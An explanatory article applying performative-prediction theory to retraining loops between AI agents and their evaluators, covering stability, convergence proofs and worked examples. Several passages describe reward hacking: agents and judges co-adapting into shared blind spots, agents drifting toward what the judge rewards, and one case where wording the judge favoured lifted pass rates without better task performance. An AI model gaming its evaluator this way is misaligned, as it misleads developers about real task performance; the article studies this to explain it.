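# Stability and Fixed Points in Loops Between AI Agents and Their Evaluators

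## The loop between an agent and its judge

An AI agent is a language model together with its prompt, memory and tools. Developers improve agents largely by scoring their outputs and then changing the agents so that later outputs score higher. The scores come from a judge, also called an evaluator, which can be a second language model with a written rubric, a reward model that predicts human preferences, or a person. Repeating this process creates a feedback loop, because the changed agent gives the judge different outputs to score, and developers may then adjust the judge to handle them.

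The important questions about such a loop are whether it reaches a state that further rounds don't change, and whether that state is good. Most of the vocabulary used below comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes their future training data. Its founders mostly had banks, traffic apps and recommendation systems in mind, so its concepts need some adapting to apply to agents.

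### One round

In each round, the agent answers a task, the judge scores the answer, and a person or an automatic procedure revises the agent to favor the kinds of answers that scored well. Some systems also refit the judge on the new outputs.

A small experiment by Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, shows the basic round in a simple form. The agent has eleven "strategies", each a short prefix to its prompt with its own weight. Every round, it draws a strategy at random according to the weights and answers once with that strategy and once with a fixed baseline. A judge model then picks the better answer. A win scales the strategy's weight up, and a loss scales it down about half as fast. The language model's parameters never change, but after 30 rounds the agent may be answering in quite a different style.

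*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three places where a score can change an agent: the model's weights, the selection among its samples, and persistent text. Changes to the last two require no training in the usual sense.

Training on weights alters the model's parameters. The change carries over to every later input, and nobody can easily read it off the parameters. Selection leaves the model alone. In its commonest form, best-of-n, the system draws n answers and returns the one the judge scores highest. It can only return what the model could already have written, and there is a ceiling on how far it departs from the original model. Measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the departure is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Persistent text means instructions, examples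 or notes that the agent reads again on later tasks. A reviewer can see exactly what changed, although a one-line edit may alter behaviour a great deal. (Liu's strategy weights fit best here, as a kind of stored memory.)

### Fixed judges and moving judges

In selection by a fixed scorer, such as best-of-n sampling, the outputs cluster around whatever the judge scores highly, but one call has no effect on the next. In fixed-judge adaptation, the judge also stays the same, but revisions to the agent accumulate because each round starts from the agent the last round produced. In co-adaptation, the judge changes as well. Wahi distinguishes these processes because a safeguard against one may not work against another.

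*What Is Missing* (2026) uses one model as both actor and judge, and compares a "fixed judge" with a "moving judge". The fixed judge is a frozen copy of the model that writes critiques throughout training, while the moving judge is the current version, still in training. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the moving judge would give less stable feedback because any change in the actor also changes the critic.

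Several systems from 2026 deliberately adapt the agent and its judge to each other, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent for multi-step tasks and updates the model that writes its scoring rubric on the same recorded attempts, so that the rubric keeps up with the agent's newest mistakes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its method with several related ones, including EvoLM, which trains the agent and the rubric in alternating phases of 50 steps. A model trained with the method of *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) answers tens of millions of requests a day in WeChat Search. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list co-adaptation among the forces that drive reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the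 developers wanted). They argue that the agent and judge often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, write out a full round of co-adaptation in formulas, with human users as the judge. At round t the model produces outputs with distribution pₜ, and a vector wₜ describes what users currently like. The model offers K candidates. Users pick candidate x with probability proportional to exp(τ·r(x)), where r(x) measures how well the features of x line up with wₜ, and τ sets how sharply users discriminate. The developers then retrain the model on the chosen outputs, perhaps mixed with reference data from outside the loop. Finally the users' tastes shift a fraction κ of the way toward the average features φ̄ of what the new model produces:

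wₜ₊₁ = (1 − κ)wₜ + κφ̄(pₜ₊₁)

Suppose there are only two kinds of output, A and B, equally common at first, with rewards 1 and 0. With K = 2 and τ = 1, users who see one of each pick A about 73% of the time. Pairs of the same kind offer no choice between A and B, so A's share of all chosen outputs is about 62%. If the developers retrain on those outputs alone, A's share of the next model's outputs is also about 62%, and the users' tastes then start to adjust to that mix.

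A judge can also change without anyone intending it. Liu measured how much training an agent on one kind of task changed the strategies it later settled on for another. With GPT-4o as judge, the average effect was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June, under the same protocol and model name. An experimenter who assumed the judge was fixed would have drawn opposite conclusions in the two months. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update by the provider, but a further run on June 27, through a different access service, found a strong effect again, so a fault in the June batch is also possible.

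### Where performative prediction comes from

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work with theory and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

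In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that a forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let the forecast and the outcome be numbers between 0 and 1, and let R be the function that gives the outcome each published forecast would cause. If R is continuous, some forecast must equal the outcome it causes, because R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The argument shows that a fixed point exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast will reach one.

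*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which has the same main title as the survey, founded the machine-learning version. First circulated in 2020, it extended the idea from a single published number to a model with many parameters that makes predictions about many individuals. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" counts as performing an act rather than describing one.

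### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The map has no memory: the same θ always brings about the same data, whatever came before it. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

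PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. The decoupled performative risk pulls the two apart, and scores one model on the data that another produces:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest PR(θ) of all models. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data distribution D(θ_PS), that is, if θ′ = θ_PS minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ′). Retraining, or repeated risk minimization, means repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that the last one produced and deploying it. A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model even though a better one may exist.

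Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking stability takes one deployment and one refit, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

The founding paper's example is a coin whose bias responds to the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. The best fit to the data that θ produces is then 0.1 + 0.25θ, so retraining from zero gives 0, 0.1, 0.125, 0.131 and so on, converging to the stable point at 0.133. The performative optimum is at 0.2, because a larger θ makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Average squared loss is only slightly lower at the optimum here (0.230, against 0.232 at the stable point). But a developer who began at the optimum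 and retrained once would move away from it, to 0.15.

The number ε in the example measures sensitivity. In general, a distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The change in the data is usually measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. If the sensitivity is low enough and the loss is well behaved, retraining is guaranteed to converge. More recently, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop the assumptions about how the data respond and use a weaker form of stability. Their stable mixture is a random choice among several models that is, on average, the best fit to the data the mixture brings about.

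### Two ways to read an agent loop

To use any of this, we have to decide which part of the loop is "the model" and which is "the data", and there are two sensible ways to do it.

One way to analyse the loop is to treat the judge as the model whose deployment changes the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) takes this view of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and train an agent to maximise its scores. When they repeat the cycle, they refit the reward model on the outputs of an agent optimised for the previous version. A reward model is stable if developers can train an agent against it, refit it on that agent's outputs, and get the same reward model back. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes the same coupling with two objectives, one for the reward model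 and one for the agent, each depending on the parameters of both.

The other approach is to treat the agent as the model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a router, which directs requests among language models. The router's choices determine which responses the system samples, and those responses become the router's next training data. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) likewise calls its agents' training a performative loop, in which an agent's predictions determine its actions, and its actions determine the data used to retrain its predictions.

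| | Judge as the model | Agent as the model |
|---|---|---|
| θ stands for | the judge's parameters | the agent's parameters |
| D(θ) contains | outputs of an agent optimised for that judge, with fresh labels | the agent's own outputs, as scored or filtered by the judge |
| The loss measures | error in predicting the labels | poor fit to the outputs that the judge approved |
| Retraining means | refitting the judge on the new agent's outputs | refitting the agent on newly approved outputs |
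| Hidden inside the map | the agent's whole training run | the judge, which has to stay fixed |

The translation is weakest in the bottom row. If the judge is the model, D(θ) makes sense only if the same judge always leads to much the same agent. If the agent is the model, a judge that changes between rounds changes the map, and the definitions above no longer apply directly. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by treating model and users as one system, whose equilibrium is a pair (p, w) that a full round leaves unchanged.

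### Three targets

A loop's stable point, the optimum of the loss it trains on, and the point of best performance on the real task can all differ. In the coin example, the stable point is not the optimum. The point of best performance may differ from both, because the loss need not measure performance on the real task.

Wang and colleagues write r* for the reward that developers have in mind and r̃ for the proxy that they can compute, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. The theory of performative prediction deals only with the loss someone wrote down, which corresponds to r̃. Wahi reports that in one production system, a single prompt change raised the judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored. The agent's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that task did not change.

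The gap takes a slightly different form when the judge is the model, because the loss then measures how well the judge predicts labels. If every agent trained against a reward model ended up writing the same bland, predictable kind of answer, the reward model would score those answers very accurately. It could be stable, even performatively optimal, and the answers could still be useless.

### Settling, oscillation, divergence and drift

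Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a loop simple enough to run by hand. Part of what the model has to predict is a signal that does not depend on the model, and the rest is the model's own last prediction times a feedback coefficient, here called b. With the signal set to 1, each round of retraining replaces the current value f with 1 + b·f. Starting from 0:

| b | Successive values | Behaviour |
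|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | settles at ⅔, overshooting on the way |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | oscillates |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, … | diverges |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, … | diverges in widening swings |

A loop settles when its successive states approach a fixed point. It oscillates when it keeps returning to states it has left, and it diverges when it moves away without limit. In this example, the loop settles exactly when b lies strictly between −1 and 1. Every row of the table has a fixed point, even when the loop does not settle. For b = −1, the fixed point is ½, and the values keep alternating between one side of it and the other.

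Drift is steady movement toward what the judge rewards, whether or not the agent gets better at the task. The term describes where a loop is heading, not whether it stops, so a drifting loop may well settle. For example, an agent that each round adopts a little more of the phrasing its judge rewards will stop changing once there is no more to adopt, and its scores will then look steady.

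## When repeated retraining settles at a fixed point

The fixed-point argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon left open whether repeated correction reaches the fixed point. For models that shift their own data, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape.

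Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces when θ is in use, so that a stable model is one with G(θ) = θ. The theorem involves three numbers: γ measures how strongly the loss curves, β how fast its gradient can change, and ε how far the data move when the model changes. For any two models θ and φ,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − φ‖

where ‖·‖ stands for ordinary straight-line distance. The factor εβ/γ is the feedback strength, ρ. If ρ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and everything else in the theorem follows from that.

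### The assumptions

**Strong convexity.** A loss is γ-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact:

ℓ(z; φ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(φ − θ) + (γ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. When γ > 0, the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and a larger γ means steeper sides. Ordinary convexity is the case γ = 0, which also allows flat floors and straight slopes.

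**Joint smoothness** means that the gradient of the loss changes by at most β for each unit that the parameters move, and by at most β for each unit that a data point moves. This rules out sharp corners in the loss. The short proof in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey uses only the condition on the data. The condition on the parameters matters once developers replace full refits with small gradient steps.

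**Sensitivity.** As before, the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so similar models lead to similar data. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of a government that subsidises everyone below a cutoff on a poverty score, where ε is proportional to the share of people whom a unit change in the cutoff affects. If ε is zero, the data don't depend on the model, and one refit finds the stable point.

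Rescaling the parameters θ can make ε smaller, but it leaves εβ/γ unchanged, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. For example, doubling the numbers that describe a model halves ε, but it also halves β, the gradient's response to the data, and divides γ by four.

### Why one round shrinks differences

Suppose two developers deploy different models, θ and φ, in otherwise identical worlds, and each refits once. The proof bounds the distance between their new models, G(θ) and G(φ), by evaluating the average gradient at G(φ) on both sets of data.

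1. On the data that φ produces, G(φ) is the best model, so its average gradient there is zero.
2. Turning φ's data into θ's data means moving probability an average distance of at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, moving a data point changes its gradient by at most β times the distance moved. On θ's data, then, the average gradient of G(φ) is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. The best model on θ's data is G(θ). By strong convexity, the average gradient grows at a rate of at least γ with distance from the best model. On θ's data, then, the average gradient of G(φ) is at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖.
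4. Steps 2 and 3 give an upper and a lower bound on the same gradient. Therefore γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality.

(If the best model lies on the edge of the allowed range, its gradient need not be zero. Perdomo and colleagues' full proof uses inequalities at that point and reaches the same bound.)

Now suppose ρ < 1 and run the loop. Each move is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the moves still to come after round t add up to at most ρᵗ/(1 − ρ) times the first one. That total shrinks to zero, which means the models approach a limit, and retraining leaves the limit unchanged. There can't be two such limits either. Retraining would leave both where they are, and so keep the distance between them the same, but a contraction has to shrink it. Mathematicians know this argument as Banach's fixed-point theorem. Applying the inequality once per round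 also gives the speed:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

The distance to the stable point falls geometrically, which papers on optimisation call a "linear rate". Reducing the distance to 1% of its initial value takes at most 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9, and 459 if it is 0.99. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) connects ρ to whether a model can attach valid error bars to its predictions once retraining has settled.

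Retraining usually reaches the stable point only in the limit. In practice, developers stop when an update falls below some threshold, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. A small last update is weaker evidence that the model is near the stable point when ρ is high, because the remaining distance can be up to ρ/(1 − ρ) times that update. This upper bound equals the last update when ρ = 0.5 and is nine times as large when ρ = 0.9.

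Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no faster rate can be guaranteed for plain retraining under the same assumptions. They constructed a problem that satisfies these assumptions and on which the distance shrinks no faster than ρᵗ, up to a constant. A faster guarantee requires stronger assumptions or a different procedure, such as refitting on data from earlier rounds as well.

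### What the product means for a judge

Here the judge is the model and the agents' outputs are the data. A change in the judge goes around the loop in two stages. First, developers train agents against the changed judge, and the outputs move by at most ε for each unit of change in the judge. Then they refit the judge on those outputs, and the judge moves by at most β/γ for each unit that the outputs moved. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic split the proof into the same two stages.

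Whether the loop is guaranteed to converge depends on ρ, the product of the two stages' sensitivities. If agents overreact, with ε = 2, but the refitted judge moves only 0.4 units per unit of change in the outputs, ρ is 0.8 and the loop converges. If agents react mildly, with ε = 0.5, but the judge moves 3 units per unit of change, ρ is 1.5 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The judge can be this sensitive when many different judges fit the labels almost equally well, because a slight change in the outputs may then change the best fit a lot.

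In this reading, ε covers everything that happens between publishing a new judge and collecting the outputs it leads to. A longer training run would usually raise ε, since small differences between two judges have more time to affect the agents. A penalty for departing from the original model would usually lower it. These are inferences from the definition, and no one has proved them for language models.

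### A loop with one number

Let θ be the level of thoroughness that a judge expects, counted, say, in checks per answer. Suppose that agents trained against this judge deliver a + bθ checks. If developers refit the judge by squared error, its new expectation is the average of what the agents delivered:

θ(next) = a + bθ

Agents move toward the judge's expectation when b is positive and away from it when b is negative. They might move away because a high bar leads them to give up on thoroughness and collect points elsewhere. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate a negative b with a traffic forecast, where predicting a quick trip attracts more drivers, who slow the route down.

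Perdomo and colleagues use this loop, with a = 1, to test the limits of their theorem, and it is also the recurrence from Hardt's example above. With squared error β equals γ, so the feedback strength is simply the size of b, ignoring its sign. The stable point is a/(1 − b), and every round multiplies the distance from it by b. The table takes up three of the cases from Hardt's example and adds b = 1.2, again with a = 1 and a start at 0:

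| b | Level the judge expects | Stable point | Distance from it after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 | 0.002 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … | 0.67 | 0.0007 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, … | −5 | 31 |

The feedback strength ρ is the same for b = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so a developer can't tell from ρ whether the level will climb steadily to the stable point or swing above and below it as it converges.

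Once ρ reaches 1, the loop can oscillate, as it does at b = −1, or fail in other ways. With b = 1.2 there is a stable point at −5, which is meaningless as a number of checks, and the loop moves away from it faster each round. With b = 1 there is no stable point, and the expected level rises by one check every round.

Real rubrics have a top score, which changes the last two cases. If the judge can't expect more than 10 checks, the loop with b = 1.2 reaches 10 in the seventh round and stays there. 10 is then a stable point because it is the best fit within the allowed range. A loop can therefore settle even when ρ is above 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

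Perdomo and colleagues also proved that at least one stable point exists if the range of models is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite, however large. Retraining may still never reach one, as the case b = −1 shows.

### Removing the assumptions one at a time

Dropping any one of the three conditions breaks the guarantee. The need for strong convexity is surprising, because in ordinary supervised learning a merely convex loss tends to slow training but doesn't make the final model worse. In a feedback loop, retraining with such a loss can fail completely, even if the feedback is extremely weak.

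In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and all the data sit at y = εθ. If the current θ is even slightly positive, y is positive too, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1 and the refit moves there. That makes y negative, so the next refit moves to +1. The model alternates between −1 and +1 forever for every ε above zero, even though 0 is a stable point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why the curvature of the loss matters. Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model shifts the data, which may raise the loss again by an amount proportional to the square of the change in the model. A strongly convex loss guarantees that the refit lowers the loss by an amount also proportional to that square, while a linear loss gives no such guarantee.

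The counterexample for smoothness is the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. This loss is strongly convex but has a sharp corner. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, a model that starts at θ = 2 produces data at y = 0.2, for which the best fit is θ = −5. That model shifts y to −0.5, for which the best fit is θ = 2, so retraining alternates between the two models. A change of only 0.7 in y moves θ by 7 because the gradient jumps at the corner, where a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

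The one-number loop with b ≥ 1 shows that retraining can fail to settle when sensitivity is too high. A distribution map that jumps has no finite sensitivity ε, and a loop with such a map may have no stable point. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps are common in practice because many decisions depend on whether a prediction crosses a threshold.

Strong convexity in the parameters is the condition that language models most obviously fail, because neural networks don't satisfy it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) looks for stable classifiers by requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions instead. Squared error meets this requirement for any kind of network. Khorsandi and colleagues refine the approach, and their condition is √ε·M/γ < 1, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, and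 ε now compares the shift in the data with the change in predictions.

### Small steps instead of full refits

Few developers refit a judge from scratch each round until no better fit exists. More often they nudge its parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on recent outputs, and put the result to use. Repeated gradient descent is the idealised version:

θ(next) = θ − η · (average gradient on the data that θ produces)

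In the one-number loop with loss ½(y − θ)², an update with step size η moves the judge a fraction η of the way toward its full refit. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 − b). For b = 0.5 and η = 0.5, that factor is 0.75, and the levels run 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and so on toward 2. Full retraining has a factor of 0.5, so it converges sooner.

When b is negative, small steps can help the judge converge. For b = −1 and η = 0.5, the factor is zero, so the judge reaches the stable point in one update, while full retraining would cycle forever. Small steps cannot produce convergence for b = 1.2, because the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive step size.

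Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for gradient steps was stricter than the one for full refits. Even for tiny steps, it required ε to be below γ/(β + γ), and they left open whether this stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it isn't, provided the stable point isn't on the edge of the allowed range. In that case, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges geometrically whenever ε is below γ/β, the same limit as for retraining. They also found problems at or above that limit on which gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes.

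The same limit also has a geometric explanation. The ideal update would follow the gradient computed on the data at the stable point, but the developer only has data from the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the resulting error is at most ρ times the ideal gradient's length. If ρ is 0.5, the actual update points at most 30 degrees away from the ideal one. As long as ρ is below 1, the angle stays under 90 degrees, so every update points at least partly in the right direction.

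The ICLR blog post *Performative Prediction made practical* illustrates both procedures by plotting the loss as a surface over two axes, one for the model that produces the data and one for the model under evaluation. Training moves along a slice of the surface where the data are fixed. Deployment then jumps to the diagonal, where the two models are the same. If neighbouring slices are similar and each has a single lowest point, repeating these steps leads to a point on the diagonal that is also the lowest point of its slice.

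### When each round gives only a sample

So far, we have assumed that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ) in every round. In practice, the developer sees only a sample, and sampling error affects the next model, which then affects the next sample. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining still gets within a chosen distance δ of the stable point, with high probability, if the samples are large enough and ρ is below ½.

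The limit is halved because the argument allows sampling error as large as the real shift in the data, which doubles the factor per round from ρ to 2ρ. Once the model is within δ of the stable point, sampling error can still move it around but is very unlikely to push it back out of that range.

The required sample size is the weak part of this result. It grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point, because estimating a whole distribution closely in earth mover's distance is very hard in many dimensions. If εδ is 0.1, ignoring constants, that means 100 examples in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

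Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only gradients. They proved that, under a bound on gradient noise, retraining converges for any ρ below 1, even if the developer sees only one example between deployments. After k updates, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but with γ − εβ in place of γ. As ρ approaches 1, γ − εβ approaches zero and the guarantee weakens.

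They compared two schedules. "Greedy deploy" releases the model after every update, while "lazy deploy" makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before releasing the result. Suppose the number of updates between lazy releases grows as the square of the round number. Ignoring constant factors, lazy deploy then needs on the order of 100 deployments and a million examples to reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001, while greedy deploy needs about 10,000 of each. In simulations of the one-number loop with a little random noise, greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong.

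Deploying a new version of a judge means training agents against it, which can take far more resources than collecting extra outputs, so the lazy schedule is favoured. Systems that train agent and rubric in alternating phases, such as EvoLM, are already closer to this schedule.

Sampling error also builds up from round to round. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that each round's estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, with a spread that depends on earlier rounds. In the one-number loop, if each refit adds independent error with variance s², the long-run variance around the stable point is s²/(1 − b²). For b = 0.9, the standard deviation of the judge's expectation is about 2.3 times that of the error added in a single round. An observer could easily mistake this variation for a sign that the loop hasn't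 settled.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a loop much like the one between agents and a judge. Loan applicants adjust their features to get a better result from a bank's classifier, and the bank refits the classifier on the adjusted data. The starting data covered 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, with ten features for each person. About 45% of them had defaulted.

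Applicants could change three features: their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. Each one chose new features x′ to maximise

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

The first term rewards a low predicted risk of default, and the second penalizes moving away from the original features x. The applicant's best choice for the three features is x′ = x − εθ. Changing θ by one unit therefore moves each applicant's features by at most ε, so ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Applicants start from their original features every round, and changing those features does not affect whether they default.

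The bank used logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which made the loss strongly convex with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, convergence was guaranteed only for ε below about 0.027. The main experiment used ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1000, and only 0.01 met the condition.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged when ε was too large. Gradient steps behaved similarly but took longer. They converged for small ε even though none of the four values met the paper's condition for their convergence. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining settled near the performative optimum at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

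The guaranteed limit was thus very cautious here. It uses the lowest curvature the loss could have anywhere (γ) and the fastest its gradient could change (β), and an actual run may meet neither extreme. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the ten-feature simulator at ε = 100, thousands of times above the limit. They located the stable point by retraining until the model stopped changing, and lazy deploy approached it much faster than greedy deploy.

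## Why a stable point need not be a good one

Each refit compares candidate models only on data already collected, so retraining can settle on a stable model even when another would do much better on the data that its own use would produce. The difference in loss was tiny in the coin example, but some other loops converge to the worst model available.

### A limit on the distance

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every performative optimum:

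‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ

Here L_z is the most that a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and ε and γ are the sensitivity and curvature from the contraction theorem. The bound holds whether or not retraining converges.

To see why, call the distance between the two models d. Because the loss is strongly convex, the optimum's loss on the stable model's data is at least (γ/2)d² higher than the stable model's. But the optimum's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. So switching from the stable model's data to its own must cut the optimum's loss by at least (γ/2)d². The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the switch can change the loss by at most L_z·εd. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ L_z·εd, which rearranges to the bound.

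In the coin example, where θ lies between 0 and 1, L_z and γ are both 2, so the bound is 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the stable point is within 0.02 of the optimum, and a developer who has retrained to convergence has little left to gain. With ε = 0.25, the bound is 0.5, which is half the range of θ, although the true distance is 0.067. The bound is only informative when it is small compared with the range of models being considered. A penalty on large parameters raises γ, which tightens the bound, but the stable point and the optimum are then those of the penalised loss, which may not be the loss the developer cares about.

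### Converging to the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed loops with a single stable point that has the highest performative risk of all models. In a one-parameter version, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and all the data sit at z = 0.75θ. Both β and γ are 1, so the feedback strength ρ is 0.75 and retraining must converge. The best fit to data at z is θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75:

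| Round | Model θ | Its loss on its own data | Loss of the refitted model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.250 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.044 | −0.050 |

Every refit looks like an improvement, because the loss in the last column is lower than the one beside it. Deployment then shifts the data, which raises the loss by more than the refit lowered it. The performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, the stable point the loop is approaching. The best models are −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues' bound doesn't rule out any model here, because with L_z = 1 it allows a distance of 1.5 from the stable point, and no model is further than 1 from it. If θ could range from −R to R, the loss at the stable point would exceed the lowest loss by 0.25R², which grows without limit as R increases.

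The loss looks less strange when written another way:

θ²/2 − zθ = ½(z − θ)² − ½z²

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second rewards data far from zero, whatever the model predicts. One could read z as the agents' answer to a question, from a definite no (−1) to a definite yes (+1), and θ as the answer the judge expects. The loss is then low when the judge predicts well and the answers are firm. Retraining produces a judge that predicts perfectly, but agents that never give a firm answer.

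A refit holds the data fixed, so the second term has no effect on it. Adding a function of the data alone to a loss therefore leaves every refit and every stable point unchanged, but it can move the optimum anywhere. With plain squared error, the same loop would converge to the best model.

### The threshold at half the feedback strength

In Miller and colleagues' general construction, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)·‖θ‖², which has its minimum at θ = 0 when ε is below γ/(2β) and its maximum there when ε is above it. This threshold corresponds to ρ = ½, but retraining converges for any ρ below 1. When ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining on this problem therefore converges to the point where performative risk is highest.

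They also proved that the performative risk is convex below the threshold if a further condition, mixture dominance, holds. This condition requires that any fixed model have no more loss on the data produced by deploying a blend of two models than on a mixture of the data the two would produce separately. Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but the stable point still need not be optimal, as in the coin example with ρ = 0.25.

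Convexity also does not rule out a bad stable point when feedback is strong. In the thoroughness loop with b = 1.2, retraining raises θ, the number of checks the judge expects, to the cap of 10. Agents then deliver 1 + 1.2 × 10 = 13 checks, so the judge's squared error is 9. If the judge expected no checks, agents would deliver one, and the squared error would be 1. The performative risk, (1 + 0.2θ)², is convex, but retraining stops where that risk is highest in the allowed range.

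### Learning and steering

It might seem obvious that developers should aim for the optimum, but there is a serious argument against doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it:

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)]

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in that loss once the candidate's deployment shifts the data, and reducing it is steering. Retraining involves only learning, while a developer who minimises the whole expression also steers. As Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power*, such a developer can profit from pushing a population toward more predictable behaviour.

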